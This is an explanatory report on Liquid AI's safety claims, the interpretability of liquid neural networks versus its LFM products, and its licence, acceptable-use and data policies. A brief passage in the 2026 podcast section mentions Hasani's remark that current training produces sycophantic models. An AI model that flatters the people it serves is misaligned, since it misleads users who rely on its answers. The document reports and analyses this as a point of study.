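# Liquid AI's stated positions on AI safety and responsible deployment

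## The company and what its founders have said about safety

Liquid AI is a Boston company that makes AI models small enough to run on phones, laptops, cars and other devices without a connection to a data centre. It grew out of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and announced its launch on 6 December 2023 in a post titled *A New Generation of AI Models from First Principles*. Its company page lists four founders: Ramin Hasani, the chief executive; Mathias Lechner, the chief technology officer; Alexander Amini, the chief scientific officer; and Daniela Rus, who directs CSAIL. Hasani and Rus have made most of the public statements about safety.

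The founders researched liquid neural networks at MIT. An ordinary artificial neuron adds up the numbers it receives and passes the total through a simple fixed function. In a liquid neural network, each neuron follows a differential equation, so its speed of response changes with the input. The researchers took the idea from *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, and built very small networks with it, including one of 19 neurons that steered a car. The founders' case for safety starts from networks of this size, because a person might be able to inspect 19 neurons. Researchers use the term "interpretability" for how well a person can work out why a model produces a given output.

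Liquid AI's products, the Liquid Foundation Models (LFMs), are much larger and handle text, images and audio. They consist mainly of short convolutions, which blend each piece of the input with its near neighbours, and attention, the mechanism in most chatbots that lets each piece draw on distant ones. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), published on 27 October 2026, presents the newest generation, which has six models of about two billion parameters each. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The LFM3 text model fits into about a gigabyte of memory and can sort an inbox, manage a calendar or research a topic on the web. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes a bigger model, released two weeks earlier, with 24 billion parameters, of which two billion are active at a time. All these models have open weights, which means anyone can download the parameters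 and run them, whether or not the maker publishes the training data and code. In July 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Intelligence on the Edge*, Hasani put downloads at over a million a week and named Shopify and Mercedes-Benz as customers.

### Hasani's claim of control

The idea that liquid networks are easier to understand is older than the company. Around October 2021, Rus introduced Hasani, a postdoctoral researcher in the group she headed, at an MIT seminar called *Liquid Neural Networks*. She said his approach aimed at models that were more compact, sustainable and explainable than deep neural networks.

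Hasani went much further at TED on 16 April 2024, speaking as chief executive. Video Highlight's *How a Worm Could Save Humanity From Bad AI*, a summary of the talk, begins with his hope for an AI that would be a friend to humanity and help with physics, energy and human conflict. His safety argument began with the claim that AI is hard to regulate because nobody understands it. He said liquid networks rest on mathematics that people can follow, which makes them "white box systems" rather than black boxes. "You can never let it go rogue," he concluded, because someone who understands a system can keep control of it even when it becomes very capable.

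That argument holds only if liquid networks stay understandable as they grow and understanding them makes it possible to control them. Hasani focused on understanding the networks and more or less assumed that control would follow. But an engineer can know exactly why a machine did something harmful and still have had no way to stop it in time. Open weights add another problem, because a stranger who downloads a model may understand it perfectly well and want it to do harm.

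He repeated the claim that year in a panel discussion at a business summit, and Forbes published the video. He said a system of this kind is "always fully understandable", however large it becomes, and that he wanted the company to build "an AGI that we can understand". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) Rus, a co-founder who was moderating the panel, raised a more immediate worry, saying that a self-driving car that fails to detect pedestrians is a big problem and that safety-critical applications cannot have AI that makes mistakes.

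Hasani's answer was about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. He said that training a model to predict the next word amounts to building a "hallucination engine", which later training on labelled examples steers towards the wanted answers. In a transformer, the standard design behind chatbots, information flows only forward, and he thought this limited how far later training could steer the model. Liquid networks have feedback loops, as brains do, and he expected these to control hallucination better.

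LFM3 hallucinates less than its predecessor. Liquid AI reports that on one test of factual knowledge, the text model answered only 7% of questions correctly but avoided giving a wrong answer on 93% of the rest, compared with 54% for the previous model. This helps anyone who relies on the output. The improvement doesn't support Hasani's explanation, though, because LFM3 uses convolution and attention layers, which lack the feedback loops he described.

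### Rus on risk and stewardship

Rus gave her fullest account of AI risk on 10 July 2025, in a talk on governance transcribed in Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025). She spoke as director of CSAIL, but the talk also promoted Liquid AI. She told the audience that her group had started the company, and she showed charts of its models outperforming others.

Some of her criticisms of current AI were technical. She said that models are fragile outside familiar conditions, that nobody can interpret them, and that they use too much energy, citing a projection that AI would take 12% of total US power demand by 2030. She offered liquid networks as one remedy. She said that with 19 neurons in place of tens of thousands, "we can explain how the solution works", and called this an example of innovation leading to "better, safer AI".

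Rus expected an explanation because the network was small, so her reasoning is hard to apply to the company's models. She has elsewhere put the driving network at a couple of thousand parameters. LFM3's text model has 1.7 billion, several hundred thousand times as many.

Most of the risks Rus discussed in the talk were unrelated to network design. She described people misusing AI that works as intended: phishing tools that write thousands of personalised messages a minute, deepfake videos made to divide the public, and a fake chief executive on a live call who persuaded an employee to transfer millions of dollars. She sorted the risks by when they arrive, with privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks already here, effects on jobs and expertise next and less certain, and climate damage and a loss of human agency further off. She said liquid networks solve "the size problem" and called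 them "one piece of the puzzle".

For the rest she proposed what she calls AI stewardship, a commitment to making AI serve people and the planet. It means anticipating problems, limiting harm and building systems that are accountable and in line with human values, and Rus was clear that it does not mean slowing innovation. She named no law, mandatory test or capability limit that would put the commitment into practice. (An announcer cut the talk short to welcome the president of Estonia, so she may have had more to say.)

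A year later she returned to these themes in *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, an interview broadcast by NOVA on 29 July 2026. She talked about both her MIT laboratory and "our young startup", and *Full Interview*, the programme's page from the Boston broadcaster GBH, lists both roles. Her main safety argument in the interview was that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour cannot wait five or ten seconds for instructions from a distant server. At that speed, a car covers about 130 metres in five seconds. Five seconds would be a slow reply from a server, but the car would travel 13 metres in even half a second, so her argument also holds for faster replies.

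She also told NOVA that developers have to build guardrails in from the beginning. When her group started work on autonomous driving in 2015, it first held a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?" with engineers, philosophers, ethicists and science fiction writers. Researchers have since shown that an attacker can swap a car's controls over Wi-Fi, so that a driver who means to brake turns right instead. She thinks some of these problems have technical fixes and others need laws, social agreements and an educated public. She said robots and AI are tools, neither good nor bad in themselves.

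Rus presents liquid networks as easier to explain and cheaper to run, but she doesn't go as far as Hasani did in 2024. She leaves a large part of safety to institutions and focuses on phishing and fraud, which would remain problems even if a network's design could guarantee that it never went rogue.

### Hasani in 2026

Hasani's own emphasis was different by July 2026. In the long conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, he called himself a "techno optimist" and encouraged listeners to be curious about AI instead of fearing it. He talked about efficiency, chips, customers and the future of learning algorithms, but made no argument about interpretability, regulation or AI escaping control. The closest he came was to discuss reliability, remark that current training methods produce sycophantic models, and suggest that small models could strip personal details from data before it goes to the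 cloud. The host didn't ask him about safety, so I wouldn't read his silence as a retraction.

He told the host that the larger a network gets, the less structure its designers should give it, and that plain matrix multiplication works best at the largest sizes. He also said that liquid neurons are highly structured and their equations are hard to run in parallel, which limits how far they scale. These remarks bear on the TED argument because he had promised understanding at any size in 2024, yet by his later account liquid designs fit the largest models worst.

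Hasani was also more precise than Rus about what happens after training. Rus told NOVA that liquid networks "continue to learn after training". Hasani explained on The Cognitive Revolution that new inputs change how the network behaves but not its parameters, so it is not a continual learner. His account is more reassuring for safety, because a model that changed its own parameters in use could drift from the version its maker had tested.

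### How the company describes itself

Liquid AI's descriptions of its purpose have shifted over the same period, though less neatly than a before-and-after comparison suggests. In its December 2023 launch post, the company promised models that are "capable, private, and reliable". In 2024, the text accompanying the Forbes video gave the founding mission as AI that is "capable, efficient, highly aligned, and trustworthy", although nobody on the panel spoke that sentence. In this field, "aligned" means that a system acts as people intend.

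Liquid AI announced its first commercial models in September 2024. Its post *Liquid Foundation Models* referred to powerful systems "over which we have significant control". The mission statement in the same post included "best-in-class, intelligent, and efficient systems at every scale" and reliable decision-making. By the July 2025 press release for its second generation of models, Liquid AI (2025) had shortened this to efficient, general-purpose AI at every scale. Hasani used nearly the same wording on the 2026 podcast and emphasized the word "efficient". On its current home page, Liquid AI calls itself "an efficiency‑first foundation model company" and mentions latency, privacy and hardware, but not alignment or trust.

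A copy of the company page from June 2026 still used the older wording, describing Liquid AI as starting out with the mission of building "highly aligned, and trustworthy" systems. The company has not explained why it kept alignment in the story of its founding while its newer mission statements and home page stressed efficiency.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Hasani and Rus use the words "safety," "control" and "trust" to refer to at least three separate properties, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

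When Rus talks about cars and pedestrians, she means reliability in a physical machine. A model on board can respond quickly and keep working when the connection drops, which is a sound engineering reason to avoid the cloud. But a fast answer can still be wrong, so someone has to test the model on the job it will do. That job can easily change, as the Mercedes-Benz agreement shows. Rus told NOVA that the current work is a talking assistant that can open windows, adjust the heating and suggest a route, with self-driving only a possibility for later. A buyer can learn very little about that assistant from the results of a network that steers a car.

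Privacy is the easiest of the claims to check. In a SiliconANGLE (2025) report on a set of very small Liquid AI models, Hasani said that the company would "ship intelligence to the device" instead of sending data to a data centre. If the data stays on the phone, no outside server can leak it. Any developer's model can offer this protection if it is small enough, whether or not it uses liquid mathematics. The protection also depends on the application. The local assistant that Hasani sketched on The Cognitive Revolution would pass hard questions to a cloud model after a filter had removed personal information, so its privacy would depend on how well the filter worked. A provider that never sees the data also cannot notice someone using its model to write the phishing messages that Rus warns about.

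The control over a very capable system that Hasani claimed at TED is by far the most ambitious of the three properties. A model can be fast, private and dependable at sorting email without anyone knowing how to control a much more powerful successor. Good behaviour from LFM3 would not settle the question either, because a two-billion-parameter model is far from the very intelligent system he described. His claim depends on whether people can really understand liquid networks and whether that understanding carries over to the models Liquid AI sells.

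## Are small liquid networks easier to understand, and are the products like them?

### How a liquid neuron works

A liquid neuron holds one number, its state, which rises and falls over time. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, gave the rule for how it changes:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

Here x is the neuron's state and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the state fades without input. The constant A, which training adjusts, is the level towards which input pulls the state. f is a small function with trained weights. It takes the current input and the states of connected neurons and returns a single number for the strength of the response.

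Because f multiplies both x and A, it changes both the state's resting level and how fast the state approaches it. The speed depends on the effective time constant, τ/(1 + τf), which is roughly the time the state needs to cover 63% of the distance to its resting level. Suppose τ is 1 second. When f = 0, the effective time constant is 1 second and the state decays towards zero. When f = 4, it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 seconds, so the neuron reacts five times as fast and settles at 0.8A.

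Hasani and his co-authors proved that, as long as f in this equation has an upper limit, each neuron's time constant stays between two fixed limits and its state stays within a range that depends on A, however large the inputs become. Glare on a camera, for example, can't make a neuron's output grow without limit. But a steering signal can stay within its range and still cause a crash.

The equation for one neuron also isn't enough for an engineer to work out what a group of neurons has learned to do together. Anyone can look up the equations of a transformer too, and they are mostly matrix multiplication. Large models are hard to understand because training fills those equations with billions of numbers that nobody chose. The same is true of a liquid network, on a smaller scale.

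A computer has to work through the differential equation in many small time steps, which is slow. In 2022, Hasani's group published a formula that gives the state at time t directly:

x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + (1 − σ(−f·t))·h

Here g and h are two more trained functions, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula mixes g and h in proportions that change over time, at a speed that depends on the input through f. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had solved the equations in closed form. *MTLiquid* (2026), a paper on health monitoring, more carefully calls the result an approximation with a tight error bound, assuming the input holds steady between readings. Another medical paper, *Efficient Edge-AI Models for Robust ECG Abnormality Detection on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, gives the speedup as 10 to 100,000 times.

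The closed form made liquid networks need much less computation to run. It probably also made them slightly harder to interpret, because the formula no longer contains τ and A, and g and h are learned functions with no fixed physical meaning.

### Nineteen neurons and a car

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained the driving network that Rus still describes to audiences (*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, 2020). The network used camera images to steer a car and keep it in its lane. Its control part had 19 neurons and 253 synapses (weighted connections), and took as input 32 numbers that summarised each image.

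A separate convolutional network, a stack of image filters, produced those 32 numbers. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement from the institute where Lechner was a PhD student, puts the whole system at 75,000 trainable parameters. If Rus's figure of a couple of thousand covers only the control part, about 97% of the parameters are in the convolutional network. The 19 neurons receive no information about anything the filters miss, such as a cyclist. Someone who understood all 19 would know how the car turns 32 numbers into steering, but not why the filters produced those numbers.

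Even so, the system was small for its time. Yuan (2020) reported that it was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network for the same job. Its control part was 970 times sparser than that of an LSTM, a standard design for processing sequences.

The researchers had two main kinds of evidence that people could interpret the network. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and found that the roadside and the horizon mattered most. They also plotted each neuron's activity during the drive against the steering. Hasani concluded that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and said this was impossible for larger models.

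He has a point, since a person can look at 19 traces side by side. But the people who built the network also made the plots and interpreted them. The paper's abstract and figure captions don't mention any test of whether an outsider could use the plots to predict the car's behaviour on a new road or find a planted fault. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether an account of what a neuron does is correct or only plausible.

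The same study has firmer evidence on reliability. The LSTM predicted steering best on recorded footage, but in the real car it drove badly once the researchers disturbed the camera images, while the liquid network still drove well. The team ran these drives on a private track with no lane markings. They had to collect separate training data there because none of the models trained on public roads, including the liquid one, drove well on the track.

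### Drones and decision trees

Three years later, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues tested how well such networks performed in unfamiliar places (*Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, 2023). They trained six kinds of network on a human pilot's flights towards objects in a wood. Then they put a drone about 10 metres from a red camping chair and had each network fly it 40 times in each of four places. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the frame for 10 seconds. They also tested each network 10 times from 20 metres.

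| Network | Training wood | Urban lawn | Urban patio | From 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Liquid, with equation solver | 100% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Liquid, closed form | 85% | 90% | 67.5% | 90% |

Chahine and his co-authors concluded that only liquid networks, in both forms, were this robust. The closed-form results support that conclusion well, especially on the patio, where other chairs stood nearby as distractions. The solver version's results support it less well. On the lawn, it succeeded in 23 of 40 flights, compared with 25 for the LSTM.

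These figures measure performance. To assess interpretability, the researchers again used saliency maps, but they computed them on the convolutional filters in front of each network, so the maps don't show what the liquid neurons were doing. In some of the LSTM's failures, the map showed that the filters had detected the chair, yet the drone flew somewhere else. An engineer who had only the map would have expected a successful flight. The maps also became much clearer for every network when the researchers altered the training images to add variety, so liquid neurons don't fully explain the clear maps.

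In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, a follow-up study, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid networks on a simulated indoor flight and then used them to fly a drone outdoors. The results add to the evidence that liquid networks transfer well to new surroundings. Like the first drone study, the paper is mainly about performance.

Rus's group came closest to measuring interpretability directly in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022). The paper tests whether the signals inside a small neural network that controls a robot are "disentangled", meaning roughly that each one tracks a single aspect of the robot's behaviour. In image recognition, researchers can check this against a list of known factors, such as the type of object. Robot control has no such list, so the group derived a substitute from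 the robot's behaviour using decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees were used only to assess the network, which remained the controller.

This is better than reading plots by eye because another group can compute the same score. The score is still a proxy for human understanding, since a network could score well without helping its operator predict its mistakes. The researchers also wrote that compact networks are inherently easier to interpret because they have fewer neurons. By that reasoning, an ordinary 19-neuron network would have much the same advantage, and a liquid network would lose it as it grew, contrary to Hasani's promise.

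An independent assessment from August 2026 helps to sort out how much these studies established. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid AI for embodied robotics*, use "liquid AI" for the technique and declare no competing interests. They distinguish four properties:

- Traceability means that someone can inspect the internal signals and link them to an action.
- Interpretability requires an account of why the action happened that makes sense to a person.
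- Auditability requires documented evidence that others can reproduce and review.
- Formal verification asks whether specified conditions, such as a faulty sensor, could ever lead the system to break a defined safety rule.

The driving network is clearly traceable and, by its authors' own account, partly interpretable. It is also somewhat auditable, because they published their code and the data from the test drives and offered the full 193-gigabyte dataset on request. It is much further from being formally verified, since proving that each neuron's state stays in range does not prove that the car stays in its lane. Liu and colleagues judge the evidence strongest for compact controllers in narrow tasks such as lane keeping. They recommend surrounding such controllers with monitoring and fallback systems, which suggests that understanding the network is not enough to control it.

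### What Liquid AI sells

LFM3's text model has 1.7 billion parameters, about 23,000 times as many as the whole driving system, and none of its layers consists of liquid neurons. Liquid AI lists 24 layers, of which 13 are gated short convolutions, 5 use sliding-window attention and 6 use global attention. In sliding-window attention, each token (a word or part of one) can draw only on tokens within a window of 256, while in global attention it can draw on any token in the text.

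The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the previous generation, describes how the convolution layers work. Each layer computes a signal and two gates, B and C, from the numbers that represent each token. It multiplies the signal by B, blends the result across neighbouring tokens, and multiplies the blend by C. A gate value close to zero stops the signal at that point. LFM2 blended three tokens at a time, and LFM3 blends seven.

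The layer resembles the liquid neuron only in that its gates depend on the input, as f does. It has no τ, no state that evolves in continuous time and no feedback between neurons. The 2020 proofs don't cover the layer, because they rely on the form of the original equation.

Liquid AI found this design through an automated search. The candidates included closed-form liquid networks and Liquid-S4, which adds liquid-style input dependence to a state-space model, a type of sequence model that usually relies on linear equations. The engineers trained candidate designs, ran them on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip, and compared their quality across more than 50 tests, their speed and their memory use. The search repeatedly led to short convolutions with a few attention layers. Adding state-space layers or similar components didn't improve overall quality and usually made the model slower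 or increased its memory use. The comparison didn't include ease of interpretation, so there is no particular reason to expect the winning design to be easy to interpret.

Hasani gave a similar account on The Cognitive Revolution. He said the search covered 50 to 100 kinds of component and models from 10 million to 72 billion parameters, and aimed to remove human preferences from the design, "even our own biases". I find his account credible because the founders had spent a decade on liquid networks and had good reason to want the search to favor them.

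Hasani explained that the original networks are hard to run in parallel because each new state depends on the previous one through several nested nonlinear functions, so the computer has to finish one step before starting the next. The closed form removes the equation solver but not this dependence. Hasani thought the closed form might allow networks of one to ten million neurons. He put the size of such a network at 1 to 25 megabytes, small enough for a Raspberry Pi, and named speech synthesis and forecasting among its uses.

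The newest models are, if anything, further from liquid networks than the previous ones. Six of the 16 layers in the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 model use attention, compared with 11 of 24 in LFM3's text model. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls LFM2 "liquid-inspired", which seems about right. In their technical report, Liquid AI's engineers similarly describe the older liquid networks as an inspiration for LFM2, and credit them with interpretability.

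### The best case for the company

Input dependence doesn't make LFMs easier to understand than their rivals, because the rivals have it too. LSTMs have used gates since the 1990s, and Hasani himself pointed out that attention also adapts to its input. Liquid AI could still fairly say that input dependence is the most important idea in liquid networks and that it survived in LFMs. Hasani regards it as one of his group's fundamental discoveries, and says that Liquid-S4 brought it to state-space models about a year and a half before Mamba, the model that made it popular. That may well earn the group scientific credit.

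Size is a better argument, because a researcher with one ordinary graphics card can run LFM3, record everything that happens inside it and repeat an experiment hundreds of times. The model's layout also helps by limiting how far most layers can carry information. A convolution over seven tokens can carry it at most six tokens forward, and an attention window of 256 tokens can carry it 255. LFM3's thirteen convolution layers and five windowed attention layers can together carry it about 1,350 tokens. If the model uses a fact from further back than that, the fact must have passed through at least one of the six global attention layers, so an investigator knows where to start looking. This is an advantage over a model with global attention in every layer, although it shows only where information travelled, not what the model did with it.

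Open weights let outsiders do this kind of work. Liquid AI published versions of LFM3 from before and after its final training stages, so a researcher can compare them to see what those stages changed. Other developers' small open models offer many of the same opportunities. Most interpretability tools are made for transformers, so they may need some adaptation before they work on an LFM.

Nobody inside or outside the company appears to have published an interpretability study of an LFM. A good subject would be LFM3's tendency to decline factual questions it would probably get wrong. A researcher could look for the internal signal that causes the model to decline, predict how strengthening or weakening that signal would change its responses, and then alter the signal to test the prediction. A convincing result would still cover only one behaviour in one model, but it would be more relevant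 to the products than anything from the driving network.

### Open weights and open documentation

Knowing how a model works is different from knowing how it was made. A developer could publish all the code and training data for a model that nobody can interpret, or withhold the training data for a network simple enough to work through by hand. Liquid AI's models also fall short on documentation.

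*LFM2* (2026), an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, covers a version of the model with 24 billion parameters. The index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, found the final weights and a technical paper. It found no sources for the training data, no training code and no datasheet describing the data's origins and limits. The model card, a developer's summary of a model, had nothing on data sources or on risks that might arise later. The index notes that the licence has not been approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. LFM3 improves on LFM2 in one respect, because Liquid AI has released its base weights, which the index did not find for the older model.

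In its *Frequently asked questions*, Liquid AI calls its models "open weight" and explains that open source would also mean releasing the full training code, data and methodology. The company offers open-source fine-tuning tools, which let customers adapt a finished model but not retrace how Liquid AI trained it.

If LFM3 gives a wrong answer about a medicine, a researcher with the weights may be able to locate the part of the network responsible. Without the training data, though, they can't check whether the model learned the error from a bad source or generated it without one. The 2020 driving network is easier to investigate in this respect too, since its developers published the training code and offered the data on request.

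## What the licence and terms of use allow and forbid

### The licence on the weights

Anyone who downloads an LFM's weights has to follow the LFM Open License, whose full text is in Liquid AI's *LFM License*. Liquid AI adapted the licence from Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute software for free. The main addition is that a company with annual revenue of $10 million or more has to buy a licence before using the models commercially.

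In a guide last updated on 15 October 2026, Liquid AI explains how it applies the limit. It counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a small subsidiary of a large manufacturer doesn't qualify for free use. It also applies the limit separately to each company in a chain of sales. A start-up might sell a product containing an LFM without paying, while a customer with $10 million in revenue would need its own licence to use that product commercially. Non-profits are exempt when they use the models for research or other non-commercial purposes.

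The licence has no list of forbidden uses, and the guide allows companies below the limit to use the models "for any purpose". If a user breaks any term, the licence ends automatically and the user must delete every copy, which goes further than Apache 2.0. The terms are mostly about revenue, copyright notices and attribution. For example, a company that passes the model on without a copy of the licence breaks the terms, even if it means well. Using LFM3 to write phishing messages is illegal, but it doesn't break the licence if the user earns less than $10 million a year.

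Liquid AI provides the models "as is", without any warranty, and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether a model suits their purpose. It also excludes liability for damages, including for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise. Apache 2.0 has nearly the same wording, so these clauses are little evidence of how safe Liquid AI thinks its models are. They also bind only people who accept the licence. A patient injured by a device with an LFM inside would not have accepted it, so the patient's rights would depend on the law where the injury happened.

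### The stricter policy for LEAP

A developer who wanted help putting a model into a phone application could use LEAP, the software kit that Liquid AI launched in July 2025. Liquid AI's *Terms & Conditions* for the kit, last updated on 15 July 2025, make an acceptable-use policy part of the contract. An acceptable-use policy is a list of uses that a provider forbids to its customers. Liquid AI's *LEAP Acceptable Use Policy*, which has no date, bans applications of five kinds:

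- those that break any law, including laws on privacy, data protection and intellectual property;
- those that produce or spread fraudulent, deceptive or misleading information, including disinformation and spam;
- those that engage in or promote illegal activities, or help with the sale of "regulated goods and services";
- those that generate or display harassing, obscene, defamatory or "otherwise objectionable" content;
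- those intended for high-risk activities in which a failure could cause death, injury or severe environmental damage, such as running critical infrastructure, medical devices or autonomous vehicles.

Some of these bans are very broad. Read literally, the third would stop a licensed pharmacy or insurer from selling through an application built with LEAP, although Liquid AI probably didn't intend that. The fourth lets the company decide what is objectionable.

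The policy doesn't mention weapons, malware or child sexual abuse material. Its ban on illegal activity covers child sexual abuse material and most malware, but an army can develop weapons legally. The high-risk clause would probably apply to many weapons, since one that fails can kill the wrong person, but a clause about harm from failure doesn't fit well with products designed to kill.

A second list in the policy mostly protects Liquid AI's business. It forbids customers to reverse engineer the kit, resell it or use it to develop a competing product. The policy has one sentence on enforcement, under which a violation may lead to "suspension or termination" of access. It doesn't describe any monitoring, any way for outsiders to report misuse, or any appeal.

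Liquid AI has since deprecated LEAP. It no longer updates the kit and now advises developers to use something else, though they can still download the last version. The contract runs until either side ends it, so deprecation alone doesn't release existing customers from the policy.

New projects are supposed to use llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, which LEAP itself relied on. Liquid AI's *Migrating from LEAP SDK* matches each part of the kit to its replacement and confirms that model files from LEAP load directly in llama.cpp. The guide has no replacement for the acceptable-use policy, so the only published list of forbidden uses for models running on devices will apply to fewer developers as they move over.

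### One medical device by three routes

Suppose a start-up with $3 million in revenue uses a Liquid AI model in a bedside device that reads a patient's notes and monitor data and tells nurses which alarm to answer first, so a wrong ranking could kill someone. The rules the start-up must follow depend on how it gets the model.

| Route | Rules from Liquid AI | Is the device allowed? | What Liquid AI can do about it |
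|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up downloads the weights | LFM Open License | Yes | Nothing, unless the start-up breaks another term |
| Start-up uses LEAP | LEAP terms and acceptable-use policy | No | Suspend or end access to the kit |
| Large manufacturer signs a contract | Private agreement | Depends on the agreement | Whatever the agreement provides |

On the first route, the start-up needs no permission, and Liquid AI may never hear of the device. The licence could still affect the sale, because a commercial hospital with revenue above $10 million would need its own licence to use the device. A non-profit hospital that charges for care might need one too, because Liquid AI defines commercial use as any use for "direct or indirect commercial advantage". The licence doesn't require anyone to test whether the device ranks alarms correctly.

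If the start-up uses LEAP, putting the same model in the same device breaks the high-risk rule. Liquid AI could end the contract, and the start-up would then have to erase the kit and anything else it received under the agreement. It could still download the same weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and run them in llama.cpp under the open licence, though switching would take some engineering time.

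The large manufacturer can't use the open licence for a commercial product, so it has to negotiate with Liquid AI. Liquid AI could require clinical tests, limit the device to certain tasks or demand reports of failures, and the manufacturer could ask for a warranty. Or they could agree on little besides a price. The agreement is private, so outsiders can't tell which terms it contains.

Medical-device law applies on all three routes, and a regulator may require evidence that the device is safe before anyone can sell it. This oversight is the best defence of Liquid AI's permissive licence, because a regulator can examine the finished device, while a model developer usually knows very little about it. The defence is weaker for products that no regulator reviews, and a small company may not realise that its product counts as a medical device.

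### Selling to the industries on the banned list

Liquid AI seeks customers in some of the fields that the LEAP policy restricts. In the press release that launched the kit, the company presented it as a way to run AI on drones, cars and other devices. In July 2026, it listed automotive, healthcare and defence among the industries it serves. *Build with Liquid*, its page on prices and services, gives Mercedes-Benz as an example of a customer for which the company builds custom models.

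The conflict is smaller than it looks because the policy bans LEAP applications for operating autonomous vehicles, but not every application in a car. The Mercedes-Benz assistant that Rus described doesn't drive the car, so if it failed, the result would usually be only a nuisance. Similarly, a hospital can use a model to book appointments, and an army can use one to translate documents.

Liquid AI probably negotiates separate contracts for work that carries a risk of injury. This is inferred from how the company sells its models, since the contracts aren't public. It fits the LEAP terms, which describe the kit as "experimental in nature" and offer no support or warranty. A company has good reason to keep a free, experimental product out of medical devices while selling a tested version to a manufacturer that accepts some of the risk. If so, the high-risk ban protects Liquid AI from lawsuits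 at least as much as it protects the public, and doesn't mean the company considers LFMs unfit for such work.

### Hosted models and customers' data

Customers can also pay to use the models on Liquid AI's servers. Anyone can sign up through Liquid Console, the company's website for developers. Customers send text, images or audio to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and receive the model's response.

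Liquid AI's *Privacy Policy*, last updated on 30 September 2026, covers the Console and the hosted models, and refers to separate terms for their use. According to the policy, those terms set a minimum age of 18. The policy also allows the company to use customers' content to investigate "potentially illegal or prohibited activities", but doesn't list what is prohibited. The LEAP policy covers only the kit and related services, so it doesn't apply here. A customer who wants to run the bedside device through the API would have to check whether the Console terms allow it before building anything.

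The privacy policy also permits Liquid AI to train its models on customers' inputs and outputs, "depending on the Service and applicable terms". In Europe, the company relies on the legal basis of "legitimate interests", so it doesn't ask for consent first, but people there can object to this use of their personal data. The policy doesn't apply to data that Liquid AI processes on behalf of enterprise customers, whose own contracts cover it.

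OpenRouter resells access to many developers' models, and its catalogue *Liquid* shows that the permission has practical effect. OpenRouter warns that Liquid AI may keep prompts and outputs from both the free and paid versions of LFM2.5-2.6B and train on them. By OpenRouter's count, the free version has handled about 8.2 billion tokens, some 500 times as many as the paid one. A free embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, carries a similar warning. The listings for the larger LFM2.5-24B-A2B and for Liquid AI's d1 models, which sort and score content, have no such warning, but they don't promise that Liquid AI won't train on customers' text.

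*Build with Liquid* does promise customers who commission a custom model that their data never leaves their environment and that Liquid AI never trains on it. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a laptop doesn't need that promise, but if they switch to the hosted version of the same model, they may lose the privacy that Hasani advertised.

An application can also send data elsewhere while its model runs locally. Pipette, Liquid AI's application for measuring how well models run on a person's device, sends its results and diagnostic data to the company's servers. Speed measurements are much less sensitive than a patient's notes, but under terms dated 4 August 2026, users give Liquid AI a permanent, irrevocable right to publish the results and diagnostic data and license them to partners for commercial purposes.

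### How other developers restrict use

Kevin Klyman of Stanford University surveyed the policies of 30 AI developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). He found 127 distinct restrictions, which varied widely between companies, and noted that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. At the time, many companies that released open weights attached such rules to the weights themselves.

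The clearest example is Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, which requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy that bans child exploitation, malware, illegal weapons, military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. If the start-up had built software for a power station on Llama, it would have broken the licence on the weights, whichever software kit it used. In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its military ban for US national security agencies and their contractors, which makes it more plausible that Liquid AI has separate arrangements for its defence customers.

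Google took a similar approach with its first Gemma models in 2024. It published a list of prohibited uses, required anyone who redistributed the models to pass on the restrictions, and reserved the right to restrict use remotely. In 2026 it released Gemma 4 under the unmodified Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of prohibited uses. The French developer Mistral had already used Apache 2.0 for many of its open models, beginning with Mistral 7B in 2023.

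Liquid AI's licence is therefore not the only one that lists no forbidden uses. It is stricter than Mistral's or Google's current approach about who may use the models commercially, but less strict than Meta's about what they may do with them. Developers that keep their weights private can set stricter terms. Anthropic, for example, requires commercial customers to follow a separate usage policy and can cut off those who break it.

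### What a rule can do after download

Once someone has copied the weights, Liquid AI has no technical way to take them back. A model running offline sends no record of its use, and removing the original from Hugging Face doesn't affect existing copies. Google reserved the right to restrict use of its early Gemma models remotely, but it could not have done this on a computer with no internet connection. To enforce a licence, a developer has to learn of the breach, identify who is responsible and threaten to sue. That can work against a known manufacturer, but it is very unlikely to work against an anonymous fraudster.

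The company has more control over its hosted models because requests pass through its servers. It can investigate suspicious requests and close an account. But a customer who loses access to hosted LFM3 can download the same model and keep using it.

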